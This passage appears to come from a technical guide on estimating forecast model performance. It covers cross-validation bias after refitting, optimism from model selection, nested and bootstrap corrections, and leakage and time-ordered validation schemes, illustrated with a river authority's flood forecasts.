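Cross-validation estimates the procedure's score. In ten-fold cross-validation, for example, the forecasts come from ten different models. Tsamardinos and colleagues note that beginners often ask which of these models to keep. The forecaster discards all ten and uses the model fitted to all the data.

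Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that the cross-validation estimate can be statistically independent of the fitted model's true error. Their proof covers ordinary least squares with normally distributed noise and squared error, for given predictors. The true error depends on the estimated coefficients, while the estimate depends only on the residuals, the differences between the outcomes and the fitted values. In this setting, the coefficients and the residuals are independent. Cross-validation therefore cannot detect whether chance has given the forecaster an unusually bad set of coefficients. Running it on another data set with the same predictors and fresh outcomes would be just as informative about this model.

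The proof covers only that case. In simulations of logistic regression, Bates and colleagues found a small positive correlation between the estimate and the fitted model's true error. The distinction also matters less when there are many observations per parameter, because the procedure then produces nearly the same model every time.

The same reasoning applies to a single held-out period followed by a refit. The usual standard error of the held-out score leaves out the variation between fitted models, so it slightly understates the uncertainty about the refit model. Bates and colleagues judged this effect too small to be a major concern in practice.

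Error bars from cross-validation are less reliable, because each observation is used for both fitting and testing, so the fold scores are not independent. In one simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 predictors, intervals designed to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. In *Validating the Validation*, Robinson, Glen and Lee (2019) simulated three-fold cross-validation with 300 observations and a classifier whose ROC-AUC was about 0.75. The estimates were often off by more than 0.05, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only 79.7% of the time.

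A forecaster who wants the score of one particular model has to leave some data out of its fitting. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, combine that model's own test score with the average test score from many other random splits of the data. The simpler version of their estimate is

estimate = (s/σ² + μ/τ²) / (1/σ² + 1/τ²)

where s is the model's own test score, σ² is the sampling variance of that score, μ is the average over the splits, and τ² is the variance of the true scores of models fitted to different splits. In their simulations with 150 observations, μ was the better guide when the test set was small and s was better when it was large. The combination matched or beat both.

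A refit model has no test score of its own, which is equivalent to having one with infinite σ². The formula then reduces to μ, an estimate of the procedure's score. A forecaster who quotes a validation score for a refit model is therefore in effect quoting an estimate of the procedure's score.

### When it is fair to borrow the score

The borrowed score is a fair estimate under these conditions:

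- The refit repeats the tested procedure, with the same candidate predictors, settings and rule for setting the threshold. Some methods make this difficult. For example, a boosted model may stop adding trees when its score on validation data stops improving. After a refit on all the data there is no validation data left, so the modeller has to fix the number of trees in advance.
- Nobody used the score to choose the model, or the modeller has corrected for that choice.
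- More data makes the procedure better, or at least no worse.
- The procedure is stable, so that adding the test months changes its forecasts only moderately. Widely varying scores across folds are a warning sign, although small folds also vary by chance.
- The cases to be forecast resemble the test cases. For dated observations this is often the hardest condition to meet.

Applying an earlier model's precision and recall to the refit model is riskier than applying its ROC-AUC, because a refit that shifts all the probabilities changes the number of alarms at a fixed threshold.

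### Why the borrowed score can be too low

A validation score comes from models trained on less data than the refit model was. If the training procedure improves with more data, the score will, on average, understate the refit model's skill.

Mnich, Kitlas Golińska and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Bias Corrected Cross Validation applied to Super Learning*, measured this effect on artificial data. Super learning combines the forecasts of several methods, and they began by testing six methods separately. Each data set had 5,000 predictors, of which each method used the 100 that differed most between the two classes. Because the researchers could generate unlimited new data, they could compare the ten-fold cross-validation score with the score of the full-sample model on new cases. They also fitted models to 90% of the sample, the share that ten-fold cross-validation uses. These are the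 average ROC-AUCs over 100 data sets of 200 observations:

| Method | Ten-fold cross-validation | New data, model fitted to 90% | New data, model fitted to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.817 | 0.821 | 0.853 |
| Random forest | 0.782 | 0.788 | 0.804 |
| Support vector machine | 0.777 | 0.787 | 0.803 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.770 | 0.779 | 0.792 |
| AdaBoost | 0.761 | 0.763 | 0.789 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.690 | 0.698 | 0.711 |

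Cross-validation estimates were too low for every method, by 0.026 on average. The average difference was only 0.006 when the estimates were compared with the scores of models fitted to 90% of the sample, so the smaller training sets account for about three quarters of the gap. Mnich and colleagues suggest that the rest arises because chance patterns in the training folds tend to run opposite to those in the fold left out.

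More data did not always help. With only 50 observations, AdaBoost had a ROC-AUC of 0.38 when fitted to 90% of the sample and 0.33 when fitted to all of it.

The size of this bias depends on how much the procedure still improves with more data. Suppose the gap between its score and the best it could reach with unlimited data is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of months used for fitting. The river authority tested a model fitted to 96 months and will use one fitted to 120, so the tested model's gap is 120/96, or 1.25, times the refit model's. If the refit model falls short by 0.06, the tested one fell short by 0.075, and the borrowed score is too low by 0.015. That is small compared with the standard error of 0.13, so the authority would do better to report 0.72 and mention that it may be slightly low than to add a correction it can't verify.

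### Why the best of many scores is too high

Modellers usually test many configurations (combinations of method and settings), keep the one with the best validation score, and refit it. If they report that score, it is too high on average, even though each configuration's score was fair before the choice.

Tsamardinos and colleagues give a short proof, shown here for ROC-AUC. In any data set, the highest of the N scores is at least as high as the score of the truly best configuration. Averaged over many data sets, the highest score is therefore at least as high as the best configuration's true score. The winning configuration may also be worse than the truly best one, which widens the gap between the winning score and that configuration's true score.

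Suppose N configurations all have a true ROC-AUC of 0.70, and each validation score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The expected best score is

0.70 + 0.05 × √(1 − ρ) × e(N)

where e(N) is the expected maximum of N independent standard normal values and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two configurations. The errors are usually correlated because all the configurations face the same test cases.

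| Configurations tried (N) | e(N) | Expected best score, ρ = 0 | Expected best score, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

The first few configurations add the most to the excess, which is proportional to the standard error of each score. With the river authority's standard error of 0.13, choosing the best of ten equally good configurations would add about 0.09 even if their scores had a correlation of 0.8.

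Tsamardinos and colleagues simulated between 50 and 2,000 configurations on samples of 20 to 1,000 observations. The cross-validated accuracy of the best-scoring configuration was too high in every setting, by as much as 0.17, and the excess approached zero as the samples grew. The excess can also be tiny when the problem is easy and there are few configurations. *Nested versus non-nested cross-validation*, an example from the Python library scikit-learn, tries six configurations on a data set of iris flowers and finds an average excess of 0.008.

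Selecting the best-scoring model raises the reported score, and training on less data during validation lowers it, so the reported score can be too high or too low. When Mnich and colleagues picked the best of their six methods by cross-validation, the chosen method's score was too high with 50 observations (0.67, against 0.64 on new data) and too low with 200 (0.822, against 0.851).

### Nested validation and bootstrap correction for selection

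One remedy is to score only the winner on separate test data. Nested cross-validation repeats this for every part of the data:

1. Split the data into K outer folds and set one aside.
2. Run an ordinary cross-validation on the remaining data to choose a configuration.
3. Fit that configuration to all the remaining data and score it on the fold set aside.
4. Repeat for each outer fold and average the scores.
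5. To get the final model, run the same selection on all the data and refit the winner.

The score belongs to the whole procedure of selecting a configuration and then fitting it, so the selected configuration can differ between outer folds without invalidating the score. With dated observations, the data used for scoring must also be kept out of selection, and the selection must be repeated at each forecast origin.

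Nested cross-validation takes more computing time. With K folds and C configurations, Tsamardinos and colleagues count K²C + K + 1 model fits, including those for the final model. Ten folds and 100 configurations need 10,011 fits, compared with 1,001 for ordinary cross-validation followed by a refit.

Their own method avoids the extra fits by resampling predictions that already exist:

1. Cross-validate every configuration and store the out-of-sample predictions in a table, with a row for each observation and a column for each configuration.
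2. Draw as many rows as the table has, at random and with replacement. About 37% of the rows will not appear in the draw.
3. Find the configuration with the best score on the drawn rows.
4. Score that configuration on the rows left out of the draw.
5. Repeat several hundred times and average the scores from step 4.

The winner in step 3 benefits from luck in the drawn rows, but that luck doesn't carry over to the other rows if the observations are independent. In the simulations, nested cross-validation was almost unbiased and the bootstrap method was slightly pessimistic. Their accuracy estimates differed by 0.013 on average and by at most 0.034, at 20 observations. For ROC-AUC, the bootstrap method also requires predictions from different folds to be on a comparable scale, since it ranks them together.

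Neither nested cross-validation nor the bootstrap removes the effect of smaller training sets. Mnich and colleagues used both to estimate the score of the best of six methods with 200 observations. They obtained 0.794 from nested cross-validation and 0.797 from the bootstrap, but the refit winner scored 0.851 on new data.

### Harrell's bootstrap correction of the in-sample score

Another approach starts from the refit model's in-sample score and subtracts an estimate of its optimism. Formulas for optimism exist only for certain models and metrics, but resampling can estimate it more generally. The biostatistician Frank Harrell and two colleagues described a bootstrap version in 1996. Iparragirre, Barrio and Rodríguez-Álvarez (2019), in *On the optimism correction of the area under the receiver operating characteristic*, set out the steps for ROC-AUC:

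1. Fit the model to all n observations and compute its in-sample ROC-AUC.
2. Draw n observations at random with replacement.
3. Fit the model to this resample and compute its ROC-AUC on the resample.
4. Apply the same model to the original observations and compute its ROC-AUC there.
5. Subtract the score in step 4 from the score in step 3.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a few hundred times. The average difference is the estimated optimism.
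7. Subtract the estimated optimism from the in-sample ROC-AUC.

For example, suppose a logistic regression has an in-sample ROC-AUC of 0.80. If the models fitted to resamples average 0.83 on their own resamples and 0.77 on the original data, the estimated optimism is 0.06 and the corrected score is 0.74. If the modeller also selected predictors or settings, step 3 has to repeat that selection in every resample.

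This bootstrap uses all the data for fitting and works well for logistic regression with enough observations. Iparragirre and colleagues compared correction methods in 270 simulated settings with 500 to 2,000 observations and one to ten predictors. Most methods removed nearly all the bias, but scores from a single random split varied the most. The researchers recommend either this bootstrap or ten-fold cross-validation repeated with different splits.

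The bootstrap optimism correction fails for models that memorise their data, because each resample contains about 63% of the original observations. The nearest-neighbour model from earlier, whose labels were unrelated to the predictors, has a ROC-AUC of 1 on whatever data it was fitted to, whether the full data or a resample. When a model fitted to a resample is scored on the original data, it gets the 63% it has stored right and does no better than chance on the rest, so its ROC-AUC is about 0.82. The estimated optimism is therefore 0.18 and the corrected score is 0.82, although the true score is 0.5. A fully grown random forest can have the same problem, so the river authority should not use this method to correct its score of 0.93.

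The bootstrap also assumes that the observations are independent draws from one population, but months in the same wet spell are not independent. A resample will usually contain some months from each long spell, so the model in step 3 is fitted to neighbours of the months left out. It then scores too well on the original data in step 4, which makes the estimated optimism too small and the corrected score too high.

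### Cross-audit projection

Huang's work on thresholds showed that cross-validation can estimate the miss rate and the false-positive rate less accurately than the in-sample figures do. His recent alternative for precision and recall, cross-audit projection, keeps the refit model's in-sample error rates and uses cross-validation only to estimate how much too low they are.

In the cross-audit step, the modeller splits the data into K folds and fits K models, each leaving out a different fold. For each model, the modeller computes the error rate on the data used to fit it and on the fold left out. The average difference between these two error rates is the optimism of a model fitted to (K − 1)/K of the data.

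The projection step adjusts this figure to the full sample. For the classifiers Huang studied, optimism shrinks with sample size n in proportion to n^(−2/3), so the modeller multiplies the optimism estimate by ((K − 1)/K)^(2/3) and adds the result to the full model's in-sample error rate. With two folds, the multiplier is 0.63. If models fitted to half the data miss 10% of events in-sample and 20% in the other half, the optimism at half size is 0.10 and the projected optimism is 0.063. A full-sample model with an in-sample miss rate of 0.12 then has an estimated out-of-sample miss rate of 0.183. Huang made the same adjustment on a transformed scale that keeps the rates between 0 and 1.

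He compared the methods on simulated data sets with 100 events, 100 non-events and three predictors. These are the results for one of his four scenarios, where "typical error" is the mean absolute difference from the fitted model's true rate:

| Method | False-positive rate: bias | False-positive rate: typical error | Miss rate: bias | Miss rate: typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-sample | −0.042 | 0.051 | −0.036 | 0.038 |
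| Harrell's bootstrap | −0.016 | 0.040 | −0.013 | 0.024 |
| Ten-fold cross-validation | −0.004 | 0.051 | 0.003 | 0.030 |
| Cross-audit projection | −0.003 | 0.039 | −0.002 | 0.024 |

Cross-audit projection had almost no bias, and its typical errors were smaller than those of cross-validation. It was better than the bootstrap almost entirely because it was less biased.

Huang also applied the method to blood tests from 64 women with breast cancer and 52 healthy volunteers. The classifier's in-sample recall was 0.97. The cross-validation estimate was 0.875, and the cross-audit projection estimate was 0.915, with a 95% lower bound of 0.84. The true recall is unknown, so we can't tell from this example which estimate was closest.

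The theory covers linear classifiers that minimise a weighted sum of the two error rates, and it extends to logistic regression if the threshold is chosen to minimise the same sum. For other methods, the modeller needs to know how fast optimism shrinks with sample size, which is unknown for many complex methods. The method also assumes independent observations, so it suits monthly flood records no better than Harrell's bootstrap does.

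### What software reports after a refit

scikit-learn's *GridSearchCV* tries every configuration in a list by cross-validation and refits by default. Users do not always find this clear. Galli (2025), in *when fold is not an integer, how does refit work?*, asked on the library's mailing list which data the refit uses, and the reply was that it uses the whole data set with the best settings found.

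The search object then stores the refit model as `best_estimator_` and a score as `best_score_`. According to the documentation of scikit-learn's *GridSearchCV*, this score is the winning configuration's mean cross-validated score. It is easily mistaken for the refit model's own score, but it comes from models fitted to less data and is also the best of several such scores. Calling the object's `score` method on the data used for the search instead gives the refit model's in-sample score, the equivalent of the river authority's 0.93.

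AutoGluon, an open-source tool that fits and combines many models automatically, leaves the validation score of a refit model blank. Its documentation page *TabularPredictor.refit_full* advises users to score the refit model on new test data or, if they have none, to refer to the original model's score. The page warns that without separate test data the refit model is untested and may not behave like the original.

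The borrowed score may be too high when the original is a bagged ensemble, which averages models fitted to different parts of the data. The refit replaces all of them with a single model. According to the same AutoGluon page, this makes forecasts roughly 10 to 200 times faster but usually slightly less accurate, while refitting a model that is not bagged should make it slightly more accurate.

DataRobot, a commercial modelling platform, shows "NA" for the validation, cross-validation and holdout scores of a model refit on all the data because, according to its support forum, no unseen sample remains on which to check accuracy. With both of its refit options switched on, Kumo refits the model on the training and validation data, reports that model's score on the held-out data, and then fits the final model on all the data.

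## Why is shuffled cross-validation not enough for data ordered in time?

Cross-validation scores each observation with a model fitted without it. If the observations are independent, that makes the score out-of-sample. Shuffled cross-validation assigns observations to folds at random, so the model that predicts March 2015 has usually been fitted to data from February and April 2015, and from 2020 too. A forecaster predicting next month has no data from later months.

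Leakage means fitting or choosing a model with information that would not have been available at the forecast origin. Shuffling causes some kinds of leakage and hides others.

### Neighbouring observations that nearly repeat each other

Suppose the authority issues a forecast every day, and soil moisture is one of the predictors. Soil moisture changes little overnight, so Tuesday's observation is nearly the same as Monday's. In ten-fold shuffled cross-validation, about 99% of test days therefore have a near-copy in the training data, from the day before, the day after or both.

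In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) compared correct five-fold cross-validation with deliberately leaky versions on 2,047 data sets. Copying test rows into the training data at a rate of 10% raised the ROC-AUC of flexible models by about 0.013 to 0.026. The effect was smallest for naive Bayes and logistic regression, and largest for nearest neighbours and decision trees, which can store individual cases.

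Observations can also resemble each other because they have a common origin. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) describes models that ranked lines of software by how soon programmers would remove them. Their concordance, which like ROC-AUC is the share of pairs ranked in the right order, was 0.83 when the researchers split the lines by file. But programmers often add lines to several files in one commit (a saved set of changes), and those lines tend to survive for similar lengths of time. Concordance fell to about 0.75 when the researchers kept each commit's lines on the same side of the split, and to 0.72 when they tested forward in time. Shared commits therefore account for most of the 0.11 gap between the file split and the forward test.

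### Outcome windows that overlap

If each daily forecast covers the next 30 days, a flood on day 100 makes the outcome "yes" for every forecast from day 70 to day 99. That one flood is counted as 30 events, and shuffling scatters them across the folds. A model tested on day 85 was almost certainly trained on day 84 or day 86, whose outcomes come from the same flood.

Shuffled cross-validation can make a worthless predictor look excellent. Suppose a record of 3,000 days contains ten well-separated floods of 30 days each, and the only predictor is the battery voltage of a river gauge, which drops slightly every day regardless of floods. For the nearest-neighbour model, the stored day with the closest voltage is nearly always the day before or the day after. The model therefore errs only at the edges of each flood, with about one miss and one false alarm per flood. In shuffled cross-validation,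 its precision and recall are about 0.97 and its ROC-AUC is about 0.98. But future voltages will be lower than any on record, so the closest stored day will always be the last one. Every forecast will then be the same, and the ROC-AUC will be 0.5.

Input windows can overlap too. Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, tested this with an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence of past values. They forecast daily mean temperature from 1,462 daily records. In the leaky version, they cut the whole record into windows, each with its input days and the value to forecast, and then divided the windows into training and test data. In the clean version, they divided the record first. They ran each configuration ten times and measured the root-mean-square error (RMSE), for which lower is better. These are the results with ten days of input:

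| Validation | Days ahead | RMSE, clean | RMSE, leaky | Reduction from leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold | 1 | 1.94 | 1.86 | 3.7% |
| Ten-fold | 2 | 2.09 | 1.68 | 19.3% |
| Ten-fold | 3 | 2.89 | 2.30 | 20.5% |
| Single 80/20 split | 1 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 0.2% |
| Single 80/20 split | 2 | 1.75 | 1.80 | −2.5% |
| Single 80/20 split | 3 | 2.03 | 1.98 | 2.6% |

Windows can straddle many boundaries in ten-fold validation but only one in the single split. The folds here were consecutive stretches of time, not random samples, so only windows near the edges overlapped with another fold. Shuffling would create overlap throughout the record. But each fold held about 146 days and only ten or so windows straddled each edge, so overlap alone may not explain a reduction of a fifth. The clean two-day result also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.47.

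### Preprocessing fitted on the whole record

Modellers often rescale predictors before fitting, for example by subtracting the average. If the river authority subtracts the average rainfall of 2015 to 2024 from its 2016 figures, those figures contain information about later years. When the later years are wetter, 2016 looks drier than it did at the time.

Textbooks warn against fitting preprocessing steps on the full data, but Roth found that doing so usually makes almost no difference. In nine experiments with steps such as scaling, encoding categories and removing outliers, it never raised the average ROC-AUC by more than about 0.001. Even with samples of 50 observations, scaling added only 0.005.

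The effect is larger when the preprocessing uses the outcomes. Replacing each category with its share of events, calculated with the test rows included, added 0.021. Selecting predictors on the full data added 0.018 on average in data sets with more than one predictor for every ten observations. These experiments treated the rows as independent, so they do not measure how much a strong trend would add. Fitting each preprocessing step only on data available at the forecast origin takes little extra effort and makes that estimate unnecessary.

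### Predictors recorded after the forecast date

A database compiled after the event often contains fields that were still empty on the day of the forecast. For example, the authority's records might list the pumps it hired each month. These hires would appear to predict floods very well because staff hire pumps after the water has risen. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes leakage-detection software, gives a medical example in which a model predicts a diagnosis from a billing code that results from that diagnosis.

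Lê, Abel and Laforge (2026), in *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?*, measured how including later records affects forecasts of whether students will pass a course. Their data covered 32,593 enrolments at the Open University, with dated records of clicks, submissions and scores. For a forecast on day 7, they deleted every record dated after day 7 before computing any predictor. They then repeated the process with the later records left in.

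| Random forest | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Day 7, later records removed | 0.715 |
| Day 7, later assessment records left in | 0.962 |
| Day 7, all later records left in | 0.967 |

The leaky day-7 score was higher than the best day-56 score without leakage, 0.860. Almost all of the excess came from assessments that the students had not yet taken.

If a modeller totals each student's clicks over the whole course and then filters by date, the totals still include clicks made after the forecast date. Lê and colleagues therefore cut every source table at the forecast date before joining or summarising anything. Their program also records the latest date behind each group of predictors and stops if that date is too late. However, the data did not show when students received their scores, so the researchers had to assume that a score was visible as soon as the student submitted the work.

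A forward split does not remove this kind of leakage, because the test observations' own predictors contain information that would not be available when the forecast is made. Removing late records also does not turn a random split into a forward test. Lê and colleagues split their students at random, so their score of 0.715 may still overstate how well the model would do on next year's course.

### Relations that change over time

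Suppose a dam opened halfway through the authority's ten-year record, and floods, which used to follow heavy rain, have since mostly followed releases of water from the dam. A forecaster working in the dam's first year could have learned only from the old pattern. In ten-fold shuffled cross-validation, however, each model tested on months from that year has trained on about nine-tenths of the months since the dam opened, so its score reflects knowledge of the dam's effect that the forecaster would not have had.

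Measuring instruments change too. *Breath-Dx* (2026), a benchmark for screening breath samples for disease with electronic sensors, reports that the average ROC-AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.12 when the test data came from a different period.

Shuffled cross-validation can score higher than a forward test partly because its models often have more training data. Roth removed this difference by shuffling the rows but keeping the training sets the same size as in the forward test. Across 14 data sets with genuine dates, shuffling raised the ROC-AUC by 0.023 on average, but raised it in only 57% of them. The increase was about 0.03 for an electricity market. For 92 exchange-rate data sets, in which Roth expected no usable pattern over time, the average difference was −0.006. The amount by which shuffling overstates the score thus depends heavily on how much the problem changes over time.

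### Random and forward splits on the same data

Two studies from 2026 show how much the choice of split can matter and how much its effect can vary. The first also reports PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is computed by lowering the threshold step by step, multiplying each gain in recall by the precision at that step, and adding up the results.

In the ten-month flood table, April and March have the highest scores and both had floods, so precision is 1 at each. Precision is 3/5 when the threshold is lowered to September's score and 4/7 when it is lowered to August's. Each flood adds a quarter to recall, so PR-AUC is (1 + 1 + 0.60 + 0.57)/4, or 0.79. A score with no skill has a PR-AUC close to the base rate, which is 0.40 in this table, rather than 0.5.

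Bhatt and Sharma (2026), in *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets*, studied models that flag illicit Bitcoin transactions. They had 46,564 labelled transactions in 49 time steps, and 9.8% were illicit. Every predictor used only information available by the transaction's own time step. They first fitted a logistic regression to a random 70% of the transactions and tested it on the other 30%. They then fitted it to steps 1 to 34 and tested it on steps 35 to 49.

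| Metric | Random split | Forward split |
|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 0.966 | 0.892 |
| PR-AUC | 0.769 | 0.362 |
| Precision in the top 1% of scores | 0.821 | 0.431 |

The illicit share fell from 14.3% in the early periods to 5.3% in the later ones. That fall by itself lowers precision and PR-AUC but not ROC-AUC, which is partly why ROC-AUC moved least. With an illicit share of 9.8%, a precision of 0.821 means that recall was about 42 times the false-positive rate. The same ratio with an illicit share of 5.3% would give a precision of about 0.70. The actual precision was 0.431, so the lower illicit share explains only about a third of the fall in precision.

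The rest reflects worse ranking at the top of the list. Precision in the top 1% depends on a few licit transactions with very high scores. ROC-AUC averages over all pairs of illicit and licit transactions, most of which are easy to order. Even so, the share of pairs in the wrong order more than tripled, from 3.4% to 10.8%.

The random split was also a poor guide to which model to use. On that split, a boosted-tree model reached a PR-AUC of 0.978, compared with 0.769 for the logistic regression. On the forward split, Bhatt and Sharma compared the two models by their weighted error totals, counting a missed illicit transaction as 25 false alarms. The totals were almost the same, at 7,521 and 7,579.

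Advertising data give a less consistent picture. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, used 40.4 million ad views from ten days in 2014 to predict which ones would lead to a click. Liu fitted three models on five days and tested them on each of the next four, then moved the origin forward by one day and did the same again. For comparison, Liu also fitted and tested them on a random split of all ten days. These are the ROC-AUCs, with the forward figures for the first test day after each origin:

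| Model | Random split | Forward, first origin | Forward, second origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.7455 | 0.7320 | 0.7457 |
| DeepFM (neural network) | 0.7570 | 0.7431 | 0.7562 |
| DCN-v2 (neural network) | 0.7549 | 0.7408 | 0.7558 |

At the first origin, the random split's advantage was about 0.014 for all three models. Over the four test days that followed, it ranged from −0.004 to +0.016. At the second origin, it was close to zero on the nearest day but between 0.009 and 0.019 on the third and fourth days.

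Some of the difference at the first origin may come from training size, since the random split had 4.00 million training rows and the first origin had only 3.34 million. The second origin had 3.95 million, so size cannot explain the later gaps there. Some days are also harder to forecast than others, and the random test set averages over all ten days.

A random split and a future day can give similar ROC-AUCs but different calibration errors, where calibration error is the typical gap between forecast probabilities and observed click rates. At both origins, logistic regression's calibration error was only about half as large on the random split as on the nearest future day.

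### When shuffled cross-validation is valid

One advantage of shuffled cross-validation is that it tests on every observation. It would test on all 30 floods in the river authority's ten-year record, whereas the 24-month test period contained only six.

*A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, 2018) showed that ordinary cross-validation can be used for purely autoregressive models if their errors are uncorrelated. An autoregressive model predicts each value of a series from the few values before it. Each row of its data contains one value and its predecessors, so the order of the rows does not affect the fit. If the errors are also uncorrelated, fitting to neighbouring rows does not help predict the error in the test row. In the paper's experiments, ordinary cross-validation compared favourably with both a forward test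 and a version of cross-validation that leaves gaps around the test data.

Hewamalage and colleagues, who include Bergmeir, spell out when this works:

- The model uses only past values of the series it forecasts.
- The series is stationary, which means that its statistical behaviour stays the same over time.
- The model uses enough past values to leave no correlation in its errors. The Ljung–Box test, applied to the out-of-sample errors, can check this. If correlation remains, cross-validation underestimates the true error.
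- The model treats each row separately. Exponential smoothing and recurrent networks such as LSTMs carry information along the series, so they do not qualify.

Event forecasting often breaks these conditions. When outcome windows overlap, even a perfect model has correlated errors. If a model correctly gives a 10% chance of a flood in the next 30 days, every day, and a flood then comes, its forecasts on the 30 days before the flood were all too low. Most event models also use outside predictors, such as rainfall, and base rates often drift. The theory is about squared error, so it does not directly cover ROC-AUC or precision. The authority's monthly forecasts avoid overlapping windows, but they use rainfall, and a wet spell could cause several errors in a row with the same sign.

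Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, argues that the result is not quite safe even when the errors are unpredictable from the past. The paper looks at leave-one-out validation. Let μ be the expected value of an observation given its past, ε its unpredictable part, and μ̃ the prediction from a model fitted without that observation. The squared error is then

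(μ + ε − μ̃)² = ε² + 2(μ − μ̃)ε + (μ − μ̃)²

The score is right on average only if the middle term averages zero, which generally requires μ̃ to be uncorrelated with ε. But in a time series, today's ε affects tomorrow's value, and tomorrow's row is in the training data, so the prediction for today depends slightly on today's own error. Efron's formula traces optimism to the same kind of covariance, though here the effect is indirect. It can also differ between models, and so change which one scores best.

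The bias disappears as the series grows, and Lusompa does not estimate its size, so the argument qualifies the earlier result more than it overturns it. But Hewamalage and colleagues recommend ordinary cross-validation mainly for short series, where such a bias matters most.

### Blocked and purged cross-validation

Several variants of cross-validation separate training and test observations while still using most of the data. Blocked cross-validation makes each fold a consecutive stretch of time, such as one year of a ten-year record. The training data then contain near-copies only of test observations near the edges of the block. The h-block method also leaves out h observations on each side of the test data. Purging removes training observations whose outcome windows overlap those of the test block, and an embargo extends the gap after the block.

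For example, a model might make daily forecasts of flooding over the next 30 days, with predictors that use the past 60 days of rainfall. If the test block runs from day 1,001 to day 1,100, its outcomes depend on floods from day 1,002 to day 1,130.

- Purging removes days 972 to 1,000 and days 1,101 to 1,129, because their outcome windows include some of the same days.
- An embargo of 60 more days removes days 1,130 to 1,189, because their rainfall predictors still reach back into the test outcomes.

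The modeller loses 118 training days for a test block of 100 days, and a shorter gap would leave some overlap. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026), a study of financial markets, uses gaps of 140 trading days for predictors that look back up to 60 days and outcomes up to 20 days ahead. When events are rare, a test block may contain none, which leaves its ROC-AUC undefined. The study uses only test blocks with at least five events.

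A long enough gap between training and test data deals with near-copies and overlapping windows, but not with relations that change over time, because most test blocks still have training data on both sides. A model tested on the dam's first year, for example, still learns from the years that followed. With ten equal blocks, on average half of the training data come from after the test block, and for the first block all of them do.

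*Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* (2022), which removes five days on each side of every test block, acknowledges this disadvantage and also uses a forward split. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (2026) presents it as a trade-off. Purged cross-validation tests on the whole record and fits each model to nearly all the data outside the test block, but it does not preserve time order. A forward-only method does, but it cannot test on the first stretch of data because it needs that data for fitting.

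A modeller can use one validation method to choose a configuration and another to measure performance. *KellyBoost* (2026), a paper on choosing investment portfolios, ranks configurations using purged validation on data from 2003 to 2012. It never reports the resulting score as performance, because the training data include dates later than those being scored, and it calls the score "near-in-sample by construction". To measure performance, it moves the model forward through 2013 to 2026, refitting every 21 trading days using only rows whose outcomes were already known.

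## How is rolling-origin validation carried out?

In rolling-origin validation, the modeller picks a past date, fits a model using only the data on record by then, and forecasts the following period. The modeller repeats these steps for a series of later dates, then scores all of the forecasts against what happened.

### The procedure

1. Choose the first forecast origin, late enough for the data before it to contain a reasonable number of events.
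2. Keep only the observations whose outcomes the forecaster would have known at the origin.
3. Fit the preprocessing, such as scaling and filling in missing values, to those observations.
4. Tune the settings by comparing candidates on the later part of the same observations.
5. Set the threshold, using the out-of-sample forecasts from step 4.
6. Fit the model with the chosen settings to all the observations from step 2.
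7. Forecast the period after the origin.
8. Store the forecast, the threshold and the origin, and leave them unchanged.
9. Move the origin forward and return to step 2.

Step 4 is a form of nested validation, so the final score measures the whole procedure, including tuning. Steps 2 and 3 prevent most of the leakage that shuffling allows, provided the predictors contain only what was on record at the time. Storing the forecasts in step 8, not just the scores, lets the modeller compute any metric later.

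*Machine Learning and Time-Series Foundation Models for Day-Ahead Electricity Forecasting* (2026) applies this procedure to a university building. At each origin, the refitted models use the previous 8,760 hours (365 days) to forecast the next 24. The researchers fit scalers and fill in missing values using only that origin's history, then move the origin forward by a day.

### Fixed and rolling origins

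*Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy* (Tashman, 2000) is the standard review of such tests. In a fixed-origin test, the modeller fits the model once on data up to a chosen date and forecasts everything after it. The result depends heavily on that date. According to the documentation for a rolling-origin function on the R Project's site, an outlier or a sudden shift in level can make a poor model beat a better one in a single test.

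tidymodels' *Modeling time series with tidy resampling*, a tutorial for a set of R packages, shows how much the date can matter. It forecasts monthly US alcohol sales a year ahead from 58 origins, fitting a new model to the previous 240 months each time. The average error was 2.9% on the data used for fitting and 3.7% on the following year. The in-sample error hardly varied between origins (2.8% to 3.1%), but the forecast error ranged from 2.4% to 5.5%. An analyst with only one origin could have reported any figure in that range, including one lower than the in-sample error.

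Tashman concludes that a test on a single series is more efficient and reliable when it uses rolling origins, re-estimates the coefficients at each origin and covers several test periods. Re-estimation differs from updating, which feeds new data into the model but keeps the old coefficients.

The number of origins follows from the length of the record. *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (2026) gives it for a window that moves forward one period at a time:

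K = T − h − m + 1

Here T is the number of periods in the record, h is the number used for training, and m is the number used for testing. The alcohol data have 309 months, so K is 309 − 240 − 12 + 1, or 58.

Modellers with short records are sometimes tempted to add origins near the end, where the record covers only part of the forecast period. The R documentation describes this for a series of 25 observations with forecasts up to three steps ahead. Starting eight origins at observation 15 gives eight forecasts at every step, while starting them at observation 17 gives eight forecasts one step ahead, seven two steps ahead and six three steps ahead. The later start doesn't work for an outcome such as "a flood within four quarters", because two quarters without a flood don't show whether one will occur in the next two.

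### Expanding and sliding windows

An expanding window adds observations to the training data at each new origin and removes none. A sliding window keeps the training data at a constant length by dropping the oldest observations as it adds new ones.

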